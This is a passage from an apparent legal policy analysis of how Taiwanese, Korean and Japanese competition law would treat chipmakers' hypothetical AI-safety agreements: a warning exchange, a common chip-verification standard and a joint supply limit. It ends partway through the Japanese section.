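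Taiwan's competition law is the Fair Trade Act. According to *Merger Control 2026* (Wu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), the legislature last amended it in June 2017, so the English text in TIPLO's *Fair Trade Act of 2017* (2017) is still current.

### What counts as a concerted action

Article 14 covers competitors "at the same production and/or marketing stage" that jointly determine prices, quantities, technology, products, facilities, customers or territories, or otherwise restrict each other's business. A mutual understanding is enough, even if it is not binding. The conduct must also affect how the market functions. A trade association's resolution counts if it restricts its members.

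The rule on concerted actions covers only agreements between competitors, as Chou Tai-te (2026), a judge of the Taipei High Administrative Court, points out. A deal between only TSMC and ASML, or only TSMC and SK Hynix, is therefore not a concerted action. If Samsung joins, the rule applies, because Samsung competes with both TSMC and SK Hynix. Agreements between suppliers and customers can still break Article 20, which bans, among other things, getting another firm to cut off a customer in order to injure that customer.

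The Commission may infer an understanding from market conditions, costs and profits, and from whether the firms' behaviour makes economic sense without one. If the monitor in Agreement A, the warning exchange, sends an alert, and TSMC and Samsung both reject the customer's profitable order despite having spare capacity, the Commission could suspect a joint boycott. Each firm should therefore write down its own reasons for its decision before it learns what the other has done.

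### The eight grounds for approval

Under Article 15, the Commission can approve a concerted action only if it falls under one of eight grounds and also benefits the economy as a whole and the public interest.

| Ground | Fit with the test agreements |
|---|---|
| 1. Common specifications or models that cut costs, improve quality or increase efficiency | The natural ground for Agreement B |
| 2. Joint research and development | Suits early work on Agreement B, such as tamper-proof location checks |
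| 3. Specialization, with each firm developing a separate area | None |
| 4. Agreements solely about competition in foreign markets, to secure or promote exports | Poor for Agreement C, which would reduce exports |
| 5. Joint importing | None |
| 6. Joint limits on output, sales, equipment or prices when a downturn leaves an industry struggling or overproducing | Resembles Agreement C, but chip supply is short |
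| 7. Cooperation that helps small and medium-sized firms | None |
| 8. Joint acts required for industrial development, technological innovation or operational efficiency | The best ground for Agreement A, and a second one for Agreement B |

Neither safety nor security is on Taiwan's list of grounds for clearing an agreement. The chipmakers could cite the risk of an AI catastrophe under the public-interest test, but only after showing an ordinary industrial benefit. An application that opened with the catastrophe and mentioned efficiency only in passing would therefore be poorly suited to Taiwan, even if it might work well in the EU.

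### Procedure, conditions and time limits

The Taiwan Fair Trade Commission's *Enforcement Rules of Fair Trade Law of 2014* (2014) require all participants in an agreement to apply together, and later versions have kept this rule. TSMC therefore cannot clear an agreement with Samsung unless Samsung also signs the application. The firms must submit an assessment of how the agreement would affect prices, supply, outsiders, and the economy generally.

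The Commission has three months to decide and can extend that period once, presumably by up to three more months. If the firms filed a complete application on 1 February 2027, they could expect an answer by 1 May, or by 1 August if the Commission extended the period. Under the Act's merger rules, firms may generally go ahead if the Commission misses its deadline. Article 15 has no such rule, so the chipmakers would have to keep waiting. Article 15 also has no emergency procedure, so it is poorly suited to a sudden refusal to supply a dangerous project.

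An approval lasts at most five years, and the Commission can attach conditions. The firms can request extensions of up to five years each, but must apply three to six months before the approval expires. The Commission can revoke or change an approval if the reason for it no longer exists, economic conditions change, or the firms exceed its scope or break its conditions.

When a company joins an existing agreement, the Taiwan Fair Trade Commission's *Directions on Filings for Approval or Extension of Concerted Actions* (2025) require the original applicant to submit the newcomer's quarterly prices and its production and sales figures for the past three years. If Intel joined TSMC's verification standard, TSMC would be responsible for filing a rival's commercial data. An outside law firm should collect and submit the figures, so that nobody at TSMC sees them, and mark them as trade secrets.

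The Commission must publish each approval with its conditions and time limits. This is harmless for a technical standard, but when the approval covers a warning exchange, a company hiding a training project could study the decision for clues about what the monitor looks for. The firms should ask the Commission to keep the detailed warning signs confidential.

### What the Commission has approved

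The Taiwan Fair Trade Commission's *Case Statistics on Approvals of Concerted Action* lists nine approvals in force at the end of June 2025. Seven rested on the importing ground, and six of those let companies share ships for grain or soybeans. The largest group, which shipped wheat, had 36 members. Another six companies, known as the Great Wall League, may ship corn together until May 2030. The grain approvals typically leave each company free to choose its import volumes and buy alone, bar the group from rejecting newcomers without good reason, and require regular reports to the Commission.

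The other two approvals relied on the ground for common specifications. One covered a joint credit card business run by 27 financial institutions, and the other let six ferry companies share timetables and tickets on the route to the island of Little Liuqiu. These are more useful precedents for TSMC than the grain cases because a shared ferry timetable is hardly a product specification in the usual sense. If the Commission interprets the ground that broadly, a common method for checking a chip's location should qualify.

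None of the nine approvals was based on safety or security, and the Commission does not appear to have accepted either as a reason before. The closest case is the joint shipping of materials for government agencies and state enterprises, but that also relied on the importing ground.

Taiwanese competitors may cooperate more often than the small number of approvals suggests. Wang Li-Da argues in *Structural Reflection and Reform on the Regulatory Status Quo of Horizontal Agreements in Taiwan* that prior approval has achieved little since the Act took effect in 1992, and that the Commission rarely pursues firms merely for failing to apply. Wang would replace the system with review after the fact. It would still be unwise for TSMC to skip the application, because it has most of the world's foundry sales and the Commission fined large firms in the capacitor case for exchanging information.

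### When another statute takes priority

Article 46 gives the Fair Trade Act priority over other laws on competition, except where another law contains relevant provisions that do not conflict with the Act's purposes. Those purposes include free and fair competition, consumers' interests and economic stability. *Comment on the Application of Fair Trade Act to Concerted Action of Medical Association* (Chiu, 2017) examines a doctors' association that jointly raised registration fees. Chiu treats the increase as a concerted action and reads Article 46 as bringing all competitive conduct under the Act, even in medicine, which has its own legislation.

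On that reading, a statute would not help TSMC if it merely encouraged chipmakers to cooperate on AI safety. It would have a much better chance of displacing the Act if it allowed a specified warning exchange, under public supervision and with limits on the data. The legislature could also amend the Act itself. Dutch statutes are subject to EU competition law, but Taiwan's are not subject to any higher competition law, so a Taiwanese exemption could fully protect TSMC in Taiwan.

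Export controls in Taiwan, as in the Netherlands, do not raise the question of competition clearance. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to the list of foreign entities to which firms need a licence to export sensitive goods. UDN's *綠委擬限制晶片、半導體材料及零組件出口至陸* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 a committee held a hearing on a bill that would go further, restricting exports of chips, key materials and chipmaking equipment to China. Several lawyers said the economy ministry could already do this by updating its lists. Three TSMC representatives attended but did not speak.

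### TSMC and the Taiwanese state

TSMC matters more to its home economy than any other firm in this group. It accounts for more than a third of the value of Taiwan's stock market. Liberty Times' *台積電一人武林* (2026) cites an industry estimate that Taiwan makes over 90% of advanced logic chips below 5 nanometres. When the Commission asks whether an agreement benefits "the economy as a whole", the answer would depend largely on how the agreement affects TSMC.

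The state also owns shares in TSMC through its National Development Fund. Its stake has fallen from 48.3% at the company's founding in 1987 to 6.38%, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center, but the Fund is still the largest single shareholder. The Fund's representative holds one of ten board seats, and independent directors hold seven, according to TSMC's 2025 annual report. The government therefore has some influence over TSMC's decisions but is far from controlling them.

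The Fund is part of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, whose head also nominates the Commission's members. A July 2025 amendment to the law that governs the Commission sets some limits on political influence. The seven members need the legislature's consent, serve four-year terms, and can be reappointed only once. No more than half may belong to the same party.

The Qualcomm case gives some reason to doubt that competition law and industrial policy stay separate. In 2017 the Commission fined the American chip designer NT$23.4 billion for abusing its dominance in modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks. Ten months later the two settled in court. Qualcomm gave up its claim to NT$2.73 billion and promised to invest about $700 million in Taiwan over five years. The Control Yuan, which investigates misconduct by public agencies, censured the Commission, objecting that the settlement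 did not require Qualcomm to negotiate full licences with its rivals, as the original decision had. It also distinguished a fine, which punishes past conduct, from future investment.

That history could help TSMC, since the Commission might welcome an agreement that supported the chip industry. It could also make the Commission's approval less persuasive abroad, because a foreign authority would want evidence that the Commission had considered the interests of customers and small rivals as well as TSMC's.

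The Commission does not appear to have said publicly whether it regards TSMC as a "monopolistic enterprise", the Act's term for a dominant firm. A firm can generally qualify once it has half of the relevant market, and most estimates put TSMC's share of the foundry market well above that. In January 2026 the Commission raised the annual sales threshold below which it normally does not treat a firm as monopolistic from NT$2 billion to NT$3 billion. TSMC's sales are more than a thousand times the new threshold. The Commission added that the Act permits monopolies but bans their abuse, according to UDN's *公平會上修標準 不列入獨占認定範圍的總銷售門檻調至30億元*.

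The Commission has apparently not taken a position on AI safety cooperation either. Its most relevant recent decision was on a merger. UDN reports that in October 2026 the Commission cleared Taiwan Mobile's purchase of the software company Systex and counted promoting AI applications and innovation as a benefit to the economy. It would be harder to persuade the same officials that slower AI development is a benefit.

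Taiwanese politicians are arguing over how much chip technology should leave the island. In December 2025 a legislator asked what would keep TSMC's core research in Taiwan, according to TVBS News' *Legislator questions Taiwan's technology export safeguards* (2025). The opposition Kuomintang has proposed limiting factories abroad and requiring the legislature's consent to exports of chip technology, as Liberty Times reported in February 2026. Even with the Commission's approval, Agreement B could get caught up in this dispute if its members had to share details of TSMC's packaging process with Samsung or a foreign monitor.

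### Which application TSMC could file

Agreement B, the common verification standard, is the most plausible candidate for clearance. TSMC and Samsung could apply under the ground for common specifications and argue that one method of checking chips would cost less than several incompatible ones. The argument would be stronger if the United States required tracking in exported chips, because both foundries would then need a way to check chips anyway. They could offer conditions like those in the grain cases, including open membership, freedom to develop better checks and regular reports.

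A compulsory standard, under which no member makes accelerators without the check, may be easier to fit into Article 15 than into European law, because Article 15 expressly covers unifying specifications. The public-interest test would still be difficult, because the Commission would want to know what happens to a small chip designer that cannot afford to add the check.

Agreement A might not need approval if it kept the safeguards proposed for Europe, especially the requirement that each firm make its own decisions. TSMC should ask the Commission for its view before relying on this. If the Commission thought the exchange restricted competition, the firms could apply under the eighth ground and argue that no firm can screen customers as efficiently on its own.

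They would have good evidence. A lawyer at the November hearing said that Taiwanese firms find it very hard to trace where their customers send chips. The Taipei Times (2025) relayed a Reuters report that TSMC could face a US penalty of $1 billion or more after a chip it had made turned up in a Huawei AI processor. J.W. Kuo, then economy minister, defended TSMC, saying it obeys the law wherever it operates. The Commission could easily recognize protecting the country's largest company from such penalties as a benefit.

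Customer confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers for information about shortages. Kung Ming-hsin, who then oversaw the National Development Fund and sat on TSMC's board, told legislators that TSMC would not give out confidential customer information, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. Kung is now economy minister, and his ministry runs Taiwan's export controls. An approval, like the American exemption, would leave TSMC bound by its contracts, so TSMC would need to add a clause permitting safety reports the next time it negotiates with customers.

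Agreement C, the joint supply limit, has no suitable ground. The sixth ground allows joint output limits, but only for an industry in a slump, and TSMC has more orders than it can fill. Counsel could try the eighth by arguing that the chip industry's future depends on avoiding an AI disaster. The Commission would have to read "industrial development" very broadly to accept a plan that cuts the industry's sales.

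An approval would cover only the ban on concerted actions. TSMC could still face a case under Article 9, which bans abuse by monopolistic enterprises. According to the Control Yuan's investigation report, the Commission fined Qualcomm for conduct that included refusing chips to companies that had not signed its licence. Refusing accelerators to developers that have not accepted safety terms has a similar structure, although TSMC could argue that the condition protected the public and earned it nothing.

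If Taiwan's government wanted such a limit, it could impose one itself by adding particular developers to its export-control list.

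## Clearing an agreement in Korea

Korean competition law matters most to the two Korean chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix. As in Taiwan, the competition authority can approve some restrictive agreements in advance, but the Korean list of acceptable purposes is shorter and approvals are rare. Korean competition law also does not apply to conduct that another statute allows. In a 2025 case about shipping lines, the Supreme Court made that exclusion harder to rely on.

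### What Article 40 prohibits

Article 40 of the Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act bans unfair collaborative acts, which are agreements between businesses that unfairly restrict competition. The Act lists nine types, including price-fixing and limits on production or sales, on whom a firm may deal with, and on the kinds or standards of goods. A business that causes others to make such an agreement also breaks the ban, so the monitor in Agreement A, the warning exchange, would need its own legal advice.

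Since 30 December 2021 the list has expressly covered exchanges of information such as prices and production volumes. Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025) reports that the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) first investigated banks' loan-to-value ratios, which set how much they will lend against a property, and the government bond market. In January 2026 the KFTC fined four large banks about 272 billion won over the loan-to-value ratios.

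Exchanging information can also help the KFTC prove a different offence. Article 40(5) presumes that two firms agreed if they behave alike, for instance by refusing the same customer, and have exchanged the information they would need to coordinate. The firms then have to disprove the agreement. An alert about a customer sent to both Samsung and SK Hynix could trigger this presumption if both then refused that customer.

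The word "unfairly" leaves some room for other values. In February 2026 the Seoul High Court cancelled a KFTC warning to unionised truck drivers who had made a shipyard follow their rule for dividing up work. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *화물연대 일감 분배에 '경고' 조치한 공정위* (2026), the court refused to exclude the drivers from the Act but held that the KFTC had to take account of their constitutional labour rights. Chipmakers could ask a court to give similar weight to safety. But they have no comparable constitutional right, and the court also relied on the shipyard setting the prices and volumes itself.

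The KFTC is enforcing the Act heavily. *FTC's costly crackdown on conglomerates generates little return* (Lee Min-hyung, 2026) reports that the KFTC imposed 1.82 trillion won in fines in the first nine months of the year. The KFTC has also refunded nearly 290 billion won since 2022 after courts overturned its decisions. Samsung might therefore win an appeal, but it could spend years in court first.

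### Asking for authorisation

Under Article 40(2), the KFTC can authorise an agreement that serves one of four purposes:

1. Restructuring an industry to deal with a recession.
2. Research and technical development.
3. Rationalising trading terms.
4. Making small and medium-sized firms more competitive.

The list includes neither safety nor the general public interest, and Korea has no equivalent of Taiwan's broad eighth ground. The firms must also meet the conditions in the Act's enforcement decree, which generally require the benefits to outweigh the harm to competition. The KFTC normally has 30 days to decide and can extend this by up to 30 more.

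The KFTC has rarely authorised an agreement. In 2010 it let small makers of ready-mixed concrete cooperate on quality control and research for two years, but refused to let them buy materials and sell their concrete jointly. Firms probably have little reason to apply. If they think their agreement is harmless, they can argue that it does not "unfairly" restrict competition. If they have doubts, applying would alert the KFTC to a plan that it might treat as a cartel.

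A firm can also ask the KFTC for an advance opinion on whether a planned activity would break the Act. The opinion does not bind the courts, so it is closer to a European guidance letter than to an exemption.

### Conduct that another statute allows

Under Article 116, the Act does not apply to a "legitimate act" that a business carries out in accordance with other statutes. Korean courts read this exclusion narrowly. The other statute must specifically allow an exception to free competition, and the firms must do no more than is necessary within that exception. A licence or close supervision by a ministry is not enough. The US exemption would not help either, because Article 116 concerns Korean legislation and the Supreme Court treated conflicts with foreign law as a separate question in its 2014 air-cargo ruling.

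### The shipping lines

Article 29 of the Marine Transportation Act allows international liner companies to agree on freight rates, ship deployment and cargo loading. They must notify the Minister of Oceans and Fisheries, who can stop or change an agreement that unfairly raises rates or substantially restricts competition. The idea is that ships have very high fixed costs, so unrestrained price competition could bankrupt carriers and leave a few large ones in control.

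Twenty-three Korean and foreign carriers relied on this law for routes between Korea and Southeast Asia. The KFTC found that they had agreed on rates 120 times between December 2003 and December 2018. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"Just Following the Law" vs. "Collusive Schemes"*, the carriers audited each other's rates, penalised members that broke the agreements, and refused cargo from customers that did not accept the agreed rates.

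In January 2022 the KFTC fined the carriers 96.2 billion won, about one-eighth of the amount in the investigators' initial report, according to Chambers' *Shipping 2025* (2025). The KFTC reasoned that the carriers' conduct was not a "legitimate act" because they had skipped the required notification and consultation. The carriers had notified some general rate increases and argued that the other agreements only put these into practice. India Seatrade News reports that the ministry objected to the KFTC's action, but the ministry's support did not protect the carriers.

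Evergreen, a Taiwanese carrier, challenged a KFTC fine of about 3.4 billion won in court. In February 2024 the Seoul High Court cancelled the sanctions without deciding whether Evergreen had colluded. The court reasoned that the Marine Transportation Act allowed joint rates and had its own system for dealing with excessive ones, so only the minister, not the KFTC, had authority, even though the carriers had not followed the statutory procedure.

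The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 24 April 2025. The court started from the principle that the Fair Trade Act applies to every industry unless another statute specifically provides otherwise (대법원, 2025). It gave two examples of such provisions. The Overseas Construction Promotion Act excludes parts of the Fair Trade Act by name. The Telecommunications Business Act prevents the KFTC from penalising a firm that has already been penalised under that Act for the same conduct and the same reason.

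The Marine Transportation Act has no such clause, although the legislature had amended it several times since the Fair Trade Act of 1980. The judges also found no real conflict between the two laws, at least for agreements the carriers had not notified. The Marine Transportation Act allows joint rates only if they do not unfairly and substantially restrict competition, and it lets the minister correct notified agreements. The minister can ask for contracts and tariff sheets, but the judges considered this power far too weak to uncover hidden agreements, and they concluded that both authorities could act.

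The Supreme Court did not decide whether the carriers' conduct was a "legitimate act" under what is now Article 116. It sent the case back to the High Court, where, according to MLex, the judges pressed the KFTC for evidence that Evergreen itself had taken part. In another pending case, the Korean carrier HMM argued in March 2026 that whether the shipping law takes priority should depend on whether the carriers had notified their agreement. A carrier that notified everything can still argue its case, but it can no longer be very sure of the outcome.

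The shipping industry has also tried to change the law. HANSA's *South Korea lifts antitrust regulations for shipping companies* describes an amendment that would leave joint conduct to the ministry alone. Despite its headline, the article reports only a vote in a parliamentary committee. The bill was still pending in March 2026, when Herald Business' *해운법·공정거래법 충돌 해소 필요성 제기* (2026) quoted a ministry official saying that government departments disagreed about how to set aside the Fair Trade Act. It does not appear to have passed since.

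### What a new exemption would need

If Korea wants to exempt AI safety agreements, the statute should state that Article 40 does not apply to the conduct it describes. After the Evergreen ruling, a statute that only permits cooperation is not enough, even if it puts a ministry in charge. The statute should also name the supervisor and give it power to investigate secret agreements as well as reported ones. Without that power, a court could again conclude that the legislature had left those investigations to the KFTC.

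The statute should also specify what happens to an agreement that goes beyond its notification. Suppose Samsung and SK Hynix notified a warning exchange and later added delivery volumes to the reports. The simplest rule would exempt only what they notified and leave the KFTC its full powers over the rest, so that the firms know where their protection ends.

A bill introduced in September 2026, described in iNews24's *강준현 의원, '경제적 약자 공동협상권' 공정거래법 개정안 발의* (2026), offers a model. It would let small and medium-sized firms bargain jointly with much larger customers. The bill names the parts of Article 40(1) that would not apply and limits the protection to five years. Small firms would only have to notify the KFTC. Medium-sized firms would need its acceptance, which would be automatic if it did not reply in time. The KFTC could withdraw the protection if the harm to consumers became too great,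 and could temporarily stop a joint refusal to deal while it investigated.

Samsung and SK Hynix are far too large to use this bill. They also fall outside its purpose, which is to protect weak suppliers from strong customers, because a joint refusal by the two would involve most of the world's HBM. They could still ask for a safety law that uses the same drafting technique.

Under Article 120, a ministry that wants to propose legislation with anti-competitive provisions must first consult the KFTC. The KFTC could use that consultation to ask for powers over the exchange, such as access to the monitor's records. The firms might welcome this, since an agreement supervised partly by the KFTC would be easier to defend abroad than one run only by a ministry responsible for promoting the chip industry.

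### Pressure from a ministry

Korean ministries often influence companies through administrative guidance: requests, advice or warnings without legal force. Suppose an official met with Samsung and SK Hynix and urged them to stop supplying a developer that had refused safety testing. The firms might find it hard to refuse, but Article 116 would not protect an agreement they made in response, because the request would be neither a statute nor an order under one.

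The KFTC has separate guidelines on cartels involving administrative guidance. Broadly, firms that reach their own agreement after receiving guidance still break the law, unless a statute lets the ministry direct them to act jointly. The KFTC may reduce the fine because of the ministry's role. A firm that follows the guidance without any understanding with its rivals does not break Article 40.

Government guidance can help show that firms did not agree with each other. In 2010 the KFTC fined makers of soju, a Korean spirit, for raising prices together. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies in 2014, because the tax authority had controlled the market leader's prices and the others could have followed the leader independently. If a ministry wanted Samsung and SK Hynix to refuse a customer, it should write to each separately, and the two firms should not discuss the letters.

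A pending case shows that a joint compliance project can lead to a fine. Korea's three big mobile carriers and an industry association ran a task force to comply with a law on phone subsidies. The KFTC found that between 2015 and 2022 the carriers used the task force to share data on customers switching between them and to adjust their sales incentives. The fine was about 114 billion won, later cut to 96.3 billion. The Asia Business Daily reports that KT, one of the carriers, told the High Court in January 2026 that the communications regulator had issued guidance to keep too many customers from moving to a single carrier.

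Agreement A could face the same accusation if its reports showed customers moving orders between Samsung and SK Hynix. A memory maker that can see its rival gaining customers can respond quickly, so both have less reason to cut prices. The monitor should therefore never report lost orders or totals by supplier, even if they would help it find hidden training projects.

### AI cooperation and chip legislation

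The KFTC does not appear to have said whether companies may cooperate on AI safety. Sangyun Lee (2025), in *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2024*, describes urgent Korean debates about the role of competition law in AI. The KFTC published a report on generative AI in December 2024, but it concentrated on market power and how strong firms might shut out rivals. Its officials would probably see a supply limit as an example of that problem before they saw it as a safety measure.

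Korea's special chip laws mainly offer financial support, infrastructure and protection for technology. None appears to exempt an AI safety agreement from Article 40. A 2022 law on strategic industries affects Agreement B, the common verification standard, because it requires companies to get the industry minister's approval before exporting designated technology. Samsung might therefore need permission to share details of its memory or packaging with TSMC or a foreign monitor, even if the KFTC had no objection to the standard.

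The same law lets the government adjust production and shipments for a limited time when the supply of strategic products is disrupted. This power is meant to maintain supply, so it would be a poor basis for Agreement C, the joint supply limit.

### Agreements A, B and C in Korea

| Agreement | Main risk under Article 40(1) | Closest ground for authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| A: warning exchange | Exchange of sensitive information, and a presumed joint refusal | Rationalising trading terms, a weak fit |
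| B: common verification standard | Limits on the kinds or standards of goods | Research and development for early work; rationalising trading terms for the standard itself |
| C: joint supply limit | Limits on output, sales and choice of customer | None |

**Agreement A** is possible with the safeguards suggested for Europe and Taiwan. In Korea, separate records of each firm's reasons would also help Samsung and SK Hynix rebut the presumption of an agreement. The firms should also ask the KFTC for an advance opinion, because the agency has only recently begun to apply the rules on information exchange.

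A customer that lost its supply because of a false alert might sue for damages. In August 2026 the National Assembly passed amendments that will require the KFTC to give courts its case files in such suits if the customer could not reasonably obtain the evidence itself. The duty begins one year after promulgation and applies once the KFTC has finished the case, according to Newspim's *손해배상 소송에 공정위 자료 제출 의무화* (2026). The duty generally excludes trade secrets, but a court can demand them if they are essential to proving the loss.

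**Agreement B** probably needs no authorisation in its open, voluntary form. If the firms wanted more certainty, they could seek authorisation for joint research on location checks under the second ground, and the concrete decision is a modest precedent for that. A promise not to sell chips without the check is riskier, because Article 40 expressly mentions limits on the kinds and standards of goods.

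**Agreement C** is the hardest to clear, particularly for the memory makers. If Micron joined Samsung and SK Hynix, a developer they all refused to supply would have almost nowhere else to buy HBM. All three also took part in the earlier DRAM cartel and are defendants in the current American lawsuit. Given that history, the KFTC would probably ask whether the limit in the safety terms also kept prices high.

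The recession ground cannot justify the agreement. SK Hynix's operating profit in 2025 was almost half its revenue, so it could hardly claim to be in an industry that needs help to survive. The KFTC would also recognize the method of enforcement, because the shipping lines refused customers that rejected their agreed rates, and the chipmakers would do the same to customers that rejected their agreed safety terms. The chipmakers' purpose is better, but their customers would still lose their choice of supplier.

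The firms' executives would also risk prosecution. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* reports that prosecutors increasingly acted as a second enforcer in cartel cases. Under the Act, the Prosecutor General can require the KFTC to file a criminal complaint, so the KFTC could not guarantee that executives would avoid prosecution, even if it favored the agreement.

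A memory maker that independently refused to supply a developer could still face a case for abuse of dominance. If the KFTC treated HBM as a single worldwide market, all three makers would be presumed dominant under the Act, because together they hold at least 75% of that market and each has more than 10%. SK Hynix, for example, would then have to justify a refusal, as ASML would in Europe.

As in Taiwan and the Netherlands, the government could use export controls to stop supplies to a dangerous developer abroad. It would probably need a new statute to stop supplies to a customer inside Korea.

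## Clearing an agreement in Japan

An AI safety agreement might need other Japanese firms besides Tokyo Electron. Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco are the two largest makers of silicon wafers. Shin-Etsu also competes with JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo in light-sensitive coatings for EUV lithography. Ajinomoto, a food company, makes nearly all the insulating film in the packages of advanced processors. Tokyo Electron's Japanese rivals include Screen in wafer-cleaning machines and Kokusai Electric in deposition. If several of these firms joined an agreement, some of them would be competitors even if TSMC and Samsung stayed out.

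The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) enforces Japan's competition law, the Antimonopoly Act. Until 1999 the Act let the JFTC approve cartels in recessions or for industrial rationalisation. The legislature abolished that power, and Japan now has no general approval procedure like Taiwan's. Firms can argue that their agreement does not break the Act, ask the JFTC for its view, or rely on a special statute.

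### The ban and its public-interest clause

Article 3 of the Antimonopoly Act bans "unreasonable restraint of trade". Under Article 2(6), firms commit it when they jointly fix prices or limit quantities, technology, products, facilities or customers in a way that restricts each other's business and, "contrary to the public interest", substantially restrains competition in a market. Competition is substantially restrained when it has shrunk so far that the firms can control the market by influencing price, quality or quantity more or less freely.

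Two other bans in the Act matter to a supplier like Tokyo Electron, whose customers are not its competitors. The first is on private monopolization, which in the English text published by Japanese Law Translation covers a firm that excludes or controls other businesses, alone or with others, against the public interest. The second is on unfair trade practices, which include joint refusals to deal.

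The leading case on the public interest is a criminal case about oil prices. In 1973, as oil-exporting countries raised the price of crude, sales executives of Japan's oil companies agreed five times on how much to raise the prices of their products and when. Their lawyers argued that an agreement was contrary to the public interest only if it harmed the whole economy, producers as well as consumers.

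The Supreme Court of Japan rejected that reading in February 1984. It held that the phrase normally refers to free competition itself, so a cartel is against the public interest simply because it restricts competition. As an exception, a court can weigh free competition against the interest that the conduct protects, and the conduct is lawful if it does not really conflict with the Act's ultimate purpose of protecting consumers in general and promoting the healthy development of the economy.

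AI safety could count in that weighing, because consumers have an interest in avoiding a disaster. Unlike Article 101(3) in the EU, the exception has no list of conditions, so firms can argue more freely but have less idea of what will be enough. The Court called such cases exceptional, and Japanese courts do not appear to have cleared a cartel on this ground.

The exception failed in a later case, in which twenty-five companies had agreed in advance who would win Tokyo's contracts for water meters, mainly to preserve their market shares and profits. The Supreme Court found that this destroyed the purpose of competitive bidding and was far removed from the measures the law allowed for helping small businesses. Chipmakers would face a similar comparison if Agreement C, the joint supply limit, kept prices high and bore little resemblance to any safety measure the legislature had adopted.

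### When a ministry is involved

The oil executives also argued that they had followed guidance from the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, the predecessor of today's economy ministry, METI. The ministry had told the industry to consult it before raising prices and had pushed for smaller increases.

The Court accepted that this guidance was lawful, although no statute specifically authorized it, because oil prices were in crisis, the ministry had used reasonable methods, and its aim did not conflict with the Act's purpose. An agreement that follows and cooperates with lawful guidance is not illegal, even if it looks like a violation. This may be more generous than Korean law, under which a ministry's request usually only reduces the fine.

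The executives still lost because they had agreed to raise prices together, up to whatever limit the ministry approved. They could lawfully have agreed on a price ceiling to propose to the ministry, provided that each company then decided for itself whether to raise its prices and by how much. Similarly, if METI asked Tokyo Electron and Screen to suggest which kinds of customer need extra checks, the two firms could probably agree on a proposal, but not on refusing every customer that fitted the approved description.

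The Court added that firms commit the offence as soon as they agree, even if they never carry out the agreement, and that an agreement can bind its members without any penalty for breaking it. The oil executives had also assumed that the ministry would approve. Tokyo Electron therefore could not safely sign Agreement C "subject to METI's approval" and then wait for that approval.

The Court did acquit one small oil company and its executive. The executive had attended the meetings, but the company's contracts made it practically impossible to match the agreed prices, and its rivals may well have understood that. Tokyo Electron dominates the market for coater/developers, so it would find it harder to persuade a court that the others had not counted on its participation.

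The closest precedent for Agreement C is a companion case in which the oil industry's trade association had organised production cuts. In 1980 the Tokyo High Court acquitted the association and two of its officials for lack of criminal intent, because they had believed they were cooperating with the ministry. Tsukada, a JFTC official writing in a personal capacity, explains that the JFTC does not need to prove intent to order firms to stop. The JFTC also said in its 1994 guidelines that the Act can still apply to conduct prompted by government guidance that has no specific basis in statute. A METI official's encouragement would thus help executives defend themselves in a criminal trial more than it would help their companies before the JFTC.

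### The toy-gun case

The Japan Toy Gun Cooperative Association, whose members made nearly all the air guns sold in Japan, had a safety standard that limited a pellet's energy to 0.4 joules as it left the gun. In 1990 Digicon Denshi, which was not a member, began selling the 92F, an air gun more powerful than the standard allowed.

The association asked wholesalers and retailers across the country to stop selling the 92F. It warned that shops which continued would lose their supply of members' guns. Few toy-gun shops could survive without those, so Digicon lost access to most of its customers. Digicon sued the association for damages.

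The Tokyo District Court decided the case in April 1997. It followed the Supreme Court's approach in the oil case and accepted that a boycott for safety could be lawful. In effect it asked three questions:

1. Is the aim of the standard acceptable from the viewpoint of competition policy?
2. Is the content of the standard reasonable for achieving that aim?
3. Is the way the group enforces the standard reasonable for achieving that aim?

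The association did well on the first two points, since its aim was to protect users and bystanders from injury and the court found the energy limit broadly reasonable. It failed on the third because many members were selling guns that exceeded the limit and the association had not cut them off. The 92F was not clearly more dangerous than those guns. The court therefore held that the boycott broke the Antimonopoly Act and awarded Digicon damages.

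The legislature first set a limit on air guns in 2006, which works out at just under 1 joule for an ordinary 6-millimetre pellet. The private standard that the court had accepted was more than twice as strict. Japanese judges may let an industry choose a cautious safety standard, provided it applies the standard to its own members as strictly as to outsiders.

For Agreement B, the common verification standard, the first two questions should be manageable if the firms can show by testing that the location check works. Enforcement needs more care. If members refused to package an outsider's chips because 5% of them failed to answer the coded challenges, but let Samsung stay in the scheme when 8% of its chips failed, they would repeat the toy-gun association's mistake. Members should publish the failure rate they allow, have an outside laboratory test everyone's chips, and give members and outsiders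 the same repair deadline.

Agreement C resembles the association's boycott more closely, because chipmakers could reach most AI developers only by threatening the designers and cloud companies that serve them. Treating all developers equally would also be awkward for the participants, because Samsung develops AI models, and so does SK Telecom, a sister company of SK Hynix. If those models were exempt from outside testing while a small Japanese developer lost its supply of accelerators for refusing it, the developer could probably win on the third question alone.

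### Asking the JFTC

The JFTC offers two kinds of consultation, both described in its 2025 statement of principles on economic security. Under the formal prior consultation system, a firm submits a specific plan and normally receives a written answer within 30 days of providing all the materials. If the answer is favorable, the JFTC will generally not act against the plan as described, but its view does not bind courts. The JFTC normally publishes the firm's name, the question and the answer. Firms used this procedure once in the year to March 2025.

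They prefer the informal route and used it for 1,157 consultations in the same year. The JFTC usually answers orally and keeps the matter confidential. The participants in Agreement A, the warning exchange, could start informally to keep the warning signs secret. But an oral answer gives a director little to show a foreign authority, so the participants should then seek a written answer on the general framework.

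The JFTC's guidelines on green cooperation, first published in 2023, are the best model for cooperation in the public interest. An agreement that only restricts competition, such as a price cartel, is illegal in principle even if its aim is environmental. If an agreement has both good and bad effects on competition, the JFTC considers whether the aim is reasonable and whether less restrictive means would work, and weighs the effects against each other. A voluntary standard that does not discriminate unreasonably is usually acceptable.

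When Kubota bought into a new pipe-making subsidiary of Nippon Chutetsukan in fiscal 2024, the JFTC used the green guidelines to accept lower carbon emissions as an efficiency. It also required measures to keep sensitive information from passing between the companies. But that was a merger review, and emissions are much easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### Guidance on economic security

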